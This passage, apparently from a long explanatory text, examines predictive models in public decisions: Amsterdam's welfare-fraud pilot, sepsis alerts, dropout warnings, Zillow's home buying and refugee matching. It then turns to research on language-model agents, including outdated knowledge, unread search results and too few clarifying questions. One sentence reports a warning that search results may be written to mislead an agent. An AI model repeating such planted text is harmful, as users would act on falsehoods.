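If two groups have 100 records each, with 60 labeled investigation-worthy in one and 40 in the other, the formula gives those records weights of 0.83 and 1.25, so that both groups count as having 50 in 100. Amsterdam's weights likewise reduced the influence of non-Western applicants whom investigators had found at fault and raised that of Western applicants found at fault. They did the opposite for applicants found to be in order. Unlike importance weights, these weights depend on the label, so by design they change how likely each label is for a given group. They undo part of the error if investigators had been too harsh on one group, but introduce an error if the groups' applications really did differ.

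After reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests indicated that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in 2023 (from between March and June until July or August, depending on the source) and covered almost 1,600 real applications. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, both reversals of the earlier pattern. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, and they were about as likely to find a problem as the caseworkers' investigations had been.

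There were probably too many investigations because the threshold was far too low, as Lighthouse Reports also concluded. If half the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% probability that a case was one of them. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, correcting for the lower base rate reduces that probability to about 9%. The city could have raised the threshold.

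The reversed bias is harder to explain, and nobody has determined which of the possible causes were responsible. The weights may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or the reversal may be partly due to chance, since the sample was fairly small. Investigators may also have judged differently once their findings had consequences, in which case part of the change was in the labels and not in the model.

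The city's own summary, on the municipal research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' figures also came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' first look, so no group of applications went through the old process at the same time for comparison. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

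An advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked for this in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

### When users supply the label

Investigators at least intend to judge what the label is supposed to record, but users often apply it for other reasons. Someone who marks a newsletter as spam may have subscribed to it and lost interest, so the spam filter learns to block email people no longer want as well as email they never asked for.

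With the fall-detecting watch, a label taken from the "I'm fine" button measures whether a person fell and is willing to let the watch call for help. If the share of falls that wearers deny is d, then among alarms with a given pattern of readings

recorded share of falls = true share × (1 − d)

Wearers probably deny some kinds of falls more often than others. Suppose 95% of alarms after a violent jolt are real falls, and wearers deny one in ten of those falls. Then 85.5% of these alarms are recorded as falls, and the model still learns to raise an alarm. Now suppose 70% of alarms after a slow slide from a chair are real falls, but wearers deny 60% of those falls because they feel embarrassed and nothing seems broken. Then only 28% are recorded as falls. A model that calls for help when it predicts that a fall is more likely than not will stop calling after slow slides, even when the person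 can't get up.

These numbers are invented, but developers could estimate the real ones by telephoning a random sample of wearers the day after an alarm, when admitting a fall no longer brings an ambulance. If they found that wearers deny 60% of slow falls, they could divide 28% by 0.4 to get a corrected share of 70%. Some people would deny the fall on the telephone too, so even that share might be too low.

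### Everyone uses proxies

A defender of these models can reply that people also judge by proxies. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in the Dutch law journal article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, describe how municipal officials without an algorithm draw up a profile by hand each year, such as single men with a housemate, to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers, a choice that Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

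As with the bail judges, the fair comparison is with the existing process, which few organisations measure as Amsterdam did. But that comparison doesn't justify using a poor label when a better one is available. The health systems had diagnoses on file but used bills as the label. A nurse can also notice that a patient with low bills is very ill, and act on it.

Sometimes a better label is already in the records. The New York bail study mainly predicted failure to appear, which a court can record for every released defendant without relying on the police to catch anyone. In other cases an organisation can create a better label. Amsterdam could have drawn applications at random and had two investigators check each one without knowing the model's score or each other's conclusion. Their disagreements would show how reliable the label was, and the random choice would include applications that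 no caseworker had suspected. Dutch municipalities already use random samples, among other methods, for re-examinations, according to Meuwese and colleagues. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases of fraud and put about 970 other households under investigation.

No label can record reoffending itself, because nobody can find out which individuals committed crimes that went undetected. A court can still ask how wrong re-arrest would have to be as a proxy to change a decision. Suppose a tool gives one defendant an 18% chance of re-arrest and another 12%, and each would commit at most one offence. The second is more likely to reoffend if the police are more than one and a half times as likely to catch the first after an offence. Arrest rates differ so much between places and types of offence that a gap of that size is quite possible.

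## 2021 to 2026: Accurate predictions and good decisions

Even if a court had a perfect label for reoffending and a model that predicted it well, it would have only a probability for each defendant, and someone would still have to decide what to do at 12% and at 18%. Organisations usually set a threshold and act only on the cases above it. Testing the model's accuracy is not enough to show whether this helps anyone.

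### Where to put the threshold

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Suppose a model gives a hospital patient a probability p of having it, and a nurse can either examine the patient now or wait. Write F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. Examining has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, and waiting has an expected cost of p · M. Examining is the cheaper choice when

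(1 − p) · F < p · M, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the nurse should examine everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%. The same formula gives a break-even default rate of 20% for the invented bank.

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The probabilities are calibrated. If only 1% of the patients with a score of 5% have sepsis, nurses will examine many people they should leave alone.
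- The hospital knows F and M, and they are the same for every patient.
- Examining a patient who has sepsis avoids the whole cost of the miss.
- The nurses have time for everyone above the threshold. If they don't, each extra alert delays another patient's examination, and F goes up.

A model can also be accurate on average but wrong near the point where the best decision changes. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two roads. One has a fixed cost, while the cost of the other depends on a quantity x, such as the weather. Drivers should switch roads when x is about 1. A line fitted by least squares follows the recorded costs closely but puts the switch at 4, so drivers choose badly when x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the recorded costs much worse but puts the switch in the right place, which leads to nearly perfect choices. Collecting more data where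 x is above 4 would improve the fit, but the right choice there is already obvious.

### Risk and benefit

The third assumption, that acting removes the danger, is often false because a treatment may help some patients much more than others. For example, there might be two groups of 100 patients and a treatment with 100 places.

| Deaths per 100 patients | High-risk group | Medium-risk group |
|---|---|---|
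| Without treatment | 80 | 40 |
| With treatment | 78 | 20 |
| Prevented by treatment | 2 | 20 |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives every place to the first group and saves two people. Ranking them by benefit would save 20. The risk scores are correct, so a more accurate risk model would not help.

The rule that accounts for this compares two risks:

treat if (risk without treatment − risk with treatment) × cost of a death > cost of treatment

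Ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit if treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. Here, treatment removes 2.5% of the risk in one group and 50% in the other.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, as with the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records. Raji and colleagues give that as one reason why organisations rank people by risk. They also give a moral reason, which is that many people think help should go first to those who are worst off. American homelessness services, for example, widely adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which rates people by how likely they are to become homeless again within two years without extra housing support. Serving the most vulnerable first is a defensible aim, even if others would gain more, but an agency that buys a ready-made risk score adopts that aim without discussing it.

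A forecast is enough to guide a decision if the people using it already know how the action changes the outcome for each kind of case. Otherwise they also need evidence about the action's effect. In an example from Raji and colleagues, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because everyone knows what an umbrella does. The New York bail study came close to this case, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. A school deciding which pupils to send to a counsellor may also need evidence about counselling, since it may not know what counselling does for any given pupil.

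### Wisconsin's warnings about dropouts

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools across the state a score for each pupil's chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of its records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that the scores accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just above or just below a cut-off. These pupils are nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the warning. The estimates were consistent with a single-digit percentage increase in graduation, but also with no increase. This comparison measures the effect only near the cut-off, so pupils at much higher risk may have gained more or less.

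Perdomo and colleagues also found that targeting help using information about a pupil's surroundings, such as the school and district, could be about as efficient as using individual scores. Where dropout rates are much higher in some schools than in others, a programme for everyone in those schools reaches many of the children the scores would identify.

Organisations can often help more people by enlarging a programme than by improving the model used to select participants. Suppose a school district has 1,000 places in an advising programme that prevents a fifth of the dropouts that would otherwise occur among its participants. If half of the participants would have dropped out, the programme keeps 100 of them in school. A better model that raises that share to 60% increases the number to 120. Doubling the places instead increases it to 150, even if only a quarter of the extra pupils would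 have dropped out.

In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which Liu and colleagues cite, students who received data-driven advising had a graduation rate 7 percentage points higher than the control group's. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it didn't measure how much the predictions contributed.

### Epic's sepsis model

Prediction looks more useful for sepsis, since doctors can treat it and speed matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of American hospitals.

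*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC, the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

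| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| All | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one in eight of the model's sepsis alerts was correct, and many of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

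Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The timing of the predictions matters as much as the label. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, blood cultures and antibiotics appear in the patient's record, and a model that uses the record can "predict" what the doctor already suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic model for this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its AUC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers removed predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUC fell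 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so most of the useful signal had come from doctors' suspicions.

A simple product shows why detection is only part of an alert's value:

deaths prevented = patients with sepsis × share flagged × share of those not yet treated × share of alerts staff act on × reduction in risk from earlier treatment

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 80% of them, 30% of whom have not yet been treated. If staff act on half of the alerts and earlier treatment saves 4 in 100 patients, the alerts prevent about five deaths. Raising the share of patients flagged to 90% would prevent less than one additional death, while having staff act on three quarters of the alerts would prevent more than two additional deaths.

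Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own records, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, a weakness that local training addresses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, which is a large improvement in ranking patients by risk. But the study also found that most alerts were likely to be false and that the alerts placed a heavy burden on staff. The new version's inputs include the medicines and procedures a patient has had, so a high AUC could again partly reflect treatment that has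 already begun.

### Alerts and scans that helped patients

Better evidence supports other sepsis systems. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths among 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using the COMPOSER model. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than the earlier trend predicted, a relative drop of 17%, and staff completed the recommended treatment more often. The study covered only about five months after the change and had no simultaneous control department, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

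A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, published in *JAMA* in 2024, switched on alerts in 45 hospital wards at different times, in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15% after adjustment. They used a simple rule about breathing, blood pressure and alertness rather than a learned model. A crude predictor can therefore save lives if its alerts reach staff at the right time and staff respond, which seems to be a further reason not to maximise accuracy alone.

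Breast screening provides the largest randomised test of a learned model. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software scored the mammograms of half of the 105,934 women and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
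|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The software also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. The last row is a more direct measure of benefit, since a cancer that appears between screenings is often one that the screening missed. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that almost halving the radiologists' work did not cause them to miss more cancers. The threshold in this design determines who gets a second reader, and a radiologist still reads the scans of women with low scores.

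### People who trust a score too much or too little

That safeguard works only if the radiologist disagrees with wrong scores. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions were more common than they would be from a good system, and nobody's health was at stake, so the figures may not apply in a clinic. But they are a reason to doubt that a human check removes the software's errors.

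People also ignore scores. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly selected employment caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. It ranked programmes by estimated benefit, in line with the theory. The caseworkers largely disregarded it, so even perfect recommendations would have changed little.

A perfectly rational user can still do harm with an accurate prediction. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who learns that a model predicts a cancer patient will live two months. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had the heaviest treatment available, it is probably time for palliative care. The doctor has to guess how those patients were treated, so the same prediction could lead to either decision.

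Nyberg and colleagues then simulated a doctor who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses between two doses. One wrong initial belief made her patients do worse than if she had never seen the prediction, even though the model was sound. The simulation uses a simple linear world, so it can't show how often real doctors make this mistake, but it suggests that hospitals should tell doctors what treatment the patients in the training data received.

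### Zillow's home purchases

A person selling a home may have information about it that the buyer's pricing model lacks. Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018. It forecast each home's sale price a few months ahead, based its offer on that forecast, and planned to resell the home after light repairs.

In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close its home-buying business. Its third-quarter letter to shareholders reported a write-down of $304 million, because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had already agreed to buy, and to cut about a quarter of its staff. The company said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than it had thought possible.

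Both Zillow's forecasts and its buying policy contributed to the failure. Zillow aimed for an average return close to zero on each home, before interest, so it had almost no margin for error. It bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032, which left it holding thousands of homes when prices turned out lower than forecast. A company that bought fewer homes, or demanded a larger discount, could have survived the same errors.

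A company that buys homes can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose whether to accept its offers. In an invented example, every home is worth $100,000, and the forecasts are 5% too high for half of them and 5% too low for the rest. The company offers 2% less than its forecast. Owners who know their neighbourhood accept 30% of the high offers and 10% of the low ones, so three quarters of the homes the company buys are ones it overvalued. It pays $100,450 per home on average, before repairs. A test of the forecasts on all homes would still show an average error of zero. Zillow's letter doesn't separate the losses caused by this effect from those caused by the change in the market, so the effect's share is unknown.

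### Why estimated gains run high

A computer program can cause the same kind of loss without a seller, by searching predictions for the most attractive one. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in any of ten cities, and a model's estimate for each city has a random error of typically 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 38%. An agency that sends refugees wherever the estimate is highest, and then uses the same estimates to judge its policy, will report that it has raised employment by a quarter, even though employment has not changed. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

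*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) looked for this mistake in the journal *Management Science*. It found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 that used data to design a policy and estimated its benefit. All but two used a model to estimate outcomes that nobody had observed, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

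Bastani and colleagues show that judging the policy with a second model, fitted to separate data, can also fail. In one of their examples, with numbers added for illustration, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits this closely, with a typical error of about 6. A policy based on the line chooses the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5, but the patient gets none. A second team with fresh data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction, because the line is accurate on average across doses but badly wrong at the one the policy chooses.

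A simulation of refugee placement in the United States used 43 locations and 33,000 past cases. By design, no placement plan could raise employment in the simulation, but the method from a well-known 2018 study still estimated a gain of around 60%. Published estimates of the employment gain from refugee matching ranged from 22% to 75%.

This result doesn't prove that the published gains were false. A safer estimate uses only refugees whom officials happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights each one by 1 divided by the probability of that placement. This doesn't require a model of the missing outcomes, but with 43 locations, few refugees match, so the estimate is very uncertain. The 2018 study's team replied with this calculation in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026).

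| Gain in employment, percentage points | Model's own estimate | Matching cases only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Updated data for 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |

Other versions of the calculation gave similar gains, and most of their intervals excluded zero. The team concluded that the winner's curse had not produced the original result. The gain is probably real, but the intervals are wide enough that the estimate could be twice the true value.

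### A randomised trial of refugee placement

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes for 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, that the Swiss migration authority placed between January 2020 and June 2023.

For each case, a computer randomly chose between two ways of recommending a canton, one of the country's 26 regions. The first was an algorithm that predicted employment in every canton and looked for the best overall match. The second drew a canton at random from the available places, which approximates the normal procedure. Officers didn't know which method had produced a recommendation, and they followed it 97% of the time. Each method had its own identical set of places, so the algorithm could change who went where, but not how many people went to cantons with better job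 markets.

Over the first three years, refugees in the random group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). In the last month of the third year, 44.8% of adults in the random group had a job, and the algorithm raised that by 4.6 points. An earlier Swiss calculation, using the model-based method, had predicted a gain of 11 points. The comparison is rough, because the trial involved different refugees, fewer inputs and strict nationality quotas that the earlier calculation had left out. The winner's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial doesn't show how much.

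The algorithm had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, but an effect of 3.9 points on those placed in 2022 and 2023. The likely reason is a distribution shift, because the training data came from before the pandemic. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though they had warned that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. They also developed the algorithm, but the outcomes came from government registers, and they registered their main analysis before receiving the outcome data.

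Two features of the problem made success more likely. First, the model predicted the outcome of each available decision, so it ranked cantons by their benefit to each refugee rather than ranking refugees by risk. Second, the existing procedure used no information about where a person might find work, so even a weak prediction could improve on it. The algorithm used little more than each person's age, sex, family situation, nationality, language and date of arrival, and had no data on education or work experience.

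### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that most systems of this general kind lack legitimacy. They define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and to make decisions about them on that basis. They raise seven objections:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
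- Developers often can't measure the outcome that matters.
- Training data rarely match the people whom the system will judge.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
- Technical changes can't fully repair unequal performance between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight consequential uses of predictive systems, including pretrial risk scores and dropout prediction, and finds that its seven objections apply widely. It concludes that developers should have to answer all seven before anyone relies on such a system.

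This demand for evidence is hard to fault, because Wisconsin's scores and Epic's first model had reached many schools and hospitals before outsiders measured what they achieved. But the argument goes too far as a general verdict on such systems. The Swiss algorithm fits the definition of such a system, and it helped. Its success also weakens the objection about accuracy, because how accurate a prediction has to be depends on what it replaces. It is easy to improve on a random draw but may be hard to improve on an experienced doctor. The eight examples were also chosen, so they can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

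An organization that abandons a model also has to decide by some other rule, as Amsterdam did. Liu and colleagues give the example of American housing vouchers, where agencies set priorities by category. Those categories mix health needs with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help, and nobody designed them to achieve a particular result. Several of the seven objections could apply to them too.

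The Swiss trial does not resolve the objection about contesting decisions. Refugees didn't know whether an algorithm had chosen their canton, the authority considers their preferences only in narrow exceptions such as close family ties, and the law restricts their right to move. The same was true of refugees whom the computer placed at random.

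## 2022 to 2026: Language models that read and act

Smart Check, the sepsis alerts and the refugee algorithm each made one kind of prediction from one kind of record. A large language model learns from huge numbers of web pages, books and code files, and people use the same model to answer questions, write software and plan deliveries. OpenAI's ChatGPT made these models popular from November 2022, and developers have since connected them to tools. In an *agent*, the model writes a command, such as a search or a file edit, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the result to the model as text.

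### Text as a record of the world

Training cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and fits the model to predict each token from the ones before it:

minimise over θ: average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens; θ)

In a language model's training data, the label is the token the writer used next. Nobody has to add labels by hand, so the collections can be very large. But the model learns what people write, which is a proxy for what is true. Enrique Lores took over as PayPal's chief executive on 1 March 2026, but older pages naming Alex Chriss were accurate when people wrote them, and they stay in the collection. If 95 of every 100 pages that name the chief executive say Chriss, the model gets the lowest loss by giving his name a probability of about 95%.

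Later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, notes that models acquire much of their factual knowledge in the first stage, and that gaps in this knowledge can be difficult to fill later.

An agent has the same links to the world as the fall-detecting watch, though most of them now consist of text.

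| Link | In the watch | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| World → training data | Sensors record falls, and somebody labels them | People write about events up to a certain date |
| World → live input | Sensor readings | The user's request, search results, files and the output of commands |
| Prediction | "Fall detected" | A statement or a command |
| Prediction → action | The phone places a call | A program runs the command, or a person relies on the statement |

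An agent's inputs depend on its earlier commands, because it gets a page's contents only if it opens the page. The watch, by contrast, receives its readings whatever its software does.

### The case for scale

Many failures in earlier sections came from narrow records, and there is a serious argument that language models avoid such failures. Unlike the watch trained only on hard floors, a model trained on much of the world's public text has examples of carpets, as well as asthma, bendy buses and people too embarrassed to admit a fall, so fewer situations are new to it. In the error bound for a changed setting, more records of the same kind don't reduce the distance between old and new inputs, but more varied records can. The model can look up the current value of facts that change. It can also ask the user, which the A320's software could not do.

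In 2024, Huh and others proposed a bolder version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They observed that the numbers models compute internally become more alike as the models grow, even when one model is trained on images and another on text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend came from the measurements. Some common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that the two models' results no longer matched up, and counted only similarity above the score that remained after shuffling. Most of the overall convergence then disappeared, but the models still agreed about neighbours. If one model places "dog" near "wolf",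 another tends to do so too, though not at the same distance. Chance agreement on this measure is only k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, that is 1%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the contrast between overall and neighbour similarity is still hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

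Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Two models trained on text that names Chriss as the head of PayPal will give the same answer, even if it is out of date. Agreement between text models and image models is harder to explain by a shared mistake, but it concerns how things resemble one another, and an agent usually needs a specific current fact.

On short factual questions, access to a source can matter more than a model's size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it.

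### Knowledge past the training date

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recent the built-in knowledge of current models is. Without using any tools, the models answered 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accuracy reached its lower level with facts from June 2026. The decline can be gradual, perhaps because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025 and reached its lower level with those from June 2026.

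The drop in accuracy can be steep. Li and colleagues asked for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol came within five cents or 10% of the correct figure for 87% of the quarters reported before its knowledge began to decline, and for 31% of those reported after the decline had levelled off. The later quarters were probably somewhat harder, because an older model whose training ended long before either period also did about 9 percentage points worse on them. The test required a number every time, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have said it didn't know.

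Outdated knowledge also gets into the software that agents write. Most programs use packages written by other people, and an old version of a package may lack security fixes. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that called for a package without mentioning one, and repeated each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

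| Type of package | How the version is chosen | Outdated, Opus 5.5 | Outdated, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | From the model's memory | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | From memory, unless the agent checks the catalogue | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go and Cargo (Rust) | Usually by an install command that finds the latest | 6 of 56 | 5 of 48 |
| npm and PyPI (JavaScript and Python) | Almost always by such a command | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |

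With Maven, Opus did better because it consulted the central catalogue in 24 of 30 runs, against 14 for DeepSeek. With GitHub Actions, there was no install command that checked versions, and both models failed every time. For example, they wrote version 4 of one common component when 7.0.1 was available. Looking up a version didn't always help, since DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated index. Some old versions weren't mistakes, because the agents chose them deliberately for compatibility. When Sharma and colleagues added a program that rejected outdated versions and supplied the current number, Opus finished with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs that used it, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

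### Search results that nobody opened

Search has a similar weakness, although there is strong evidence that it helps models answer questions about facts that have changed since their training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of the open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six other set-ups scored between 86% and 95%.

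Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model relied on the extracts in a list of search results. In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Across all the set-ups, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

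Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than others, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps. A further experiment gives better evidence. The model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when Walters and colleagues gave it that page. A weaker model given the page still endorsed 8 of 49. When it failed on similar questions, the current answer ranked above the old one partway through the network's computation, but the old answer overtook it in the last layers.

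Somebody may also have written a search result to mislead the agent, as sellers do with fake reviews. Walters and colleagues warn that a model may repeat such text without opening the page it came from.

### Asking before acting

Some facts aren't on any website. A dispatcher may know that a driver has to be back by 10:00 and forget to mention it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents ask about such things. They wrote 43 planning tasks in which a simulated member of staff held several facts missing from the request and the records. They measured the importance of each fact by its regret:

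regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

The loss is the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best one, or 1 if the plan is impossible to carry out. In one task, the records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but the true deadline is 10:00. For a planner with only the records, the regret is 0.353, so even the safest plan could fall 35% short of the best one. A similar fact about vehicle 2 has a regret of zero because the same plan is best either way, so a good agent would ask about vehicle 1 first.

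| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss, having to ask | Average loss, told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The best models could solve these problems almost perfectly once they had the facts, as the last column shows. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, but also 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. This small difference disappeared on the larger tasks.

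The simulation's rules made asking questions harder than it would be in an office. The simulated colleague answered only questions about a specific object, so it gave no useful reply to "Are there any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher would probably have answered. However, Tang and colleagues built the simulation from 79 sessions with real people, who often rejected a bad plan without explaining what was wrong. The failure rates are therefore rough, but the difference between having to ask about constraints and being told them is too large for this rule to explain easily.

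Agents also asked too little in other tests. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on office tasks with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer models with users who requested information but left some requirements unsaid. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of these cases. Across all the models and tasks, 53% of the questions were about something the user had already stated, and 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx". In some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing but acted anyway.

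According to *Update from Hell* (2026), coding agents that upgrade a package mostly inspect the code on the machine and run tests, though the best set-up succeeded only 49.3% of the time. Agents seem worse at using information they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of runs on one set of everyday computing tasks, gpt-oss-120b received documentation of a command that would display the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. A model might avoid a ready-made answer because it looks like cheating, so the result doesn't prove that the model overlooked the command. The study also didn't include the strongest models. On another set of tasks, a larger reasoning budget raised use of the solutions from 11% to 37% of runs.

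### Learning from model-written text

More and more of the text available for training comes from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that models get worse when each one learns from the output of the one before, a feedback loop called *model collapse*. One of the main dangers is the loss of rare cases.

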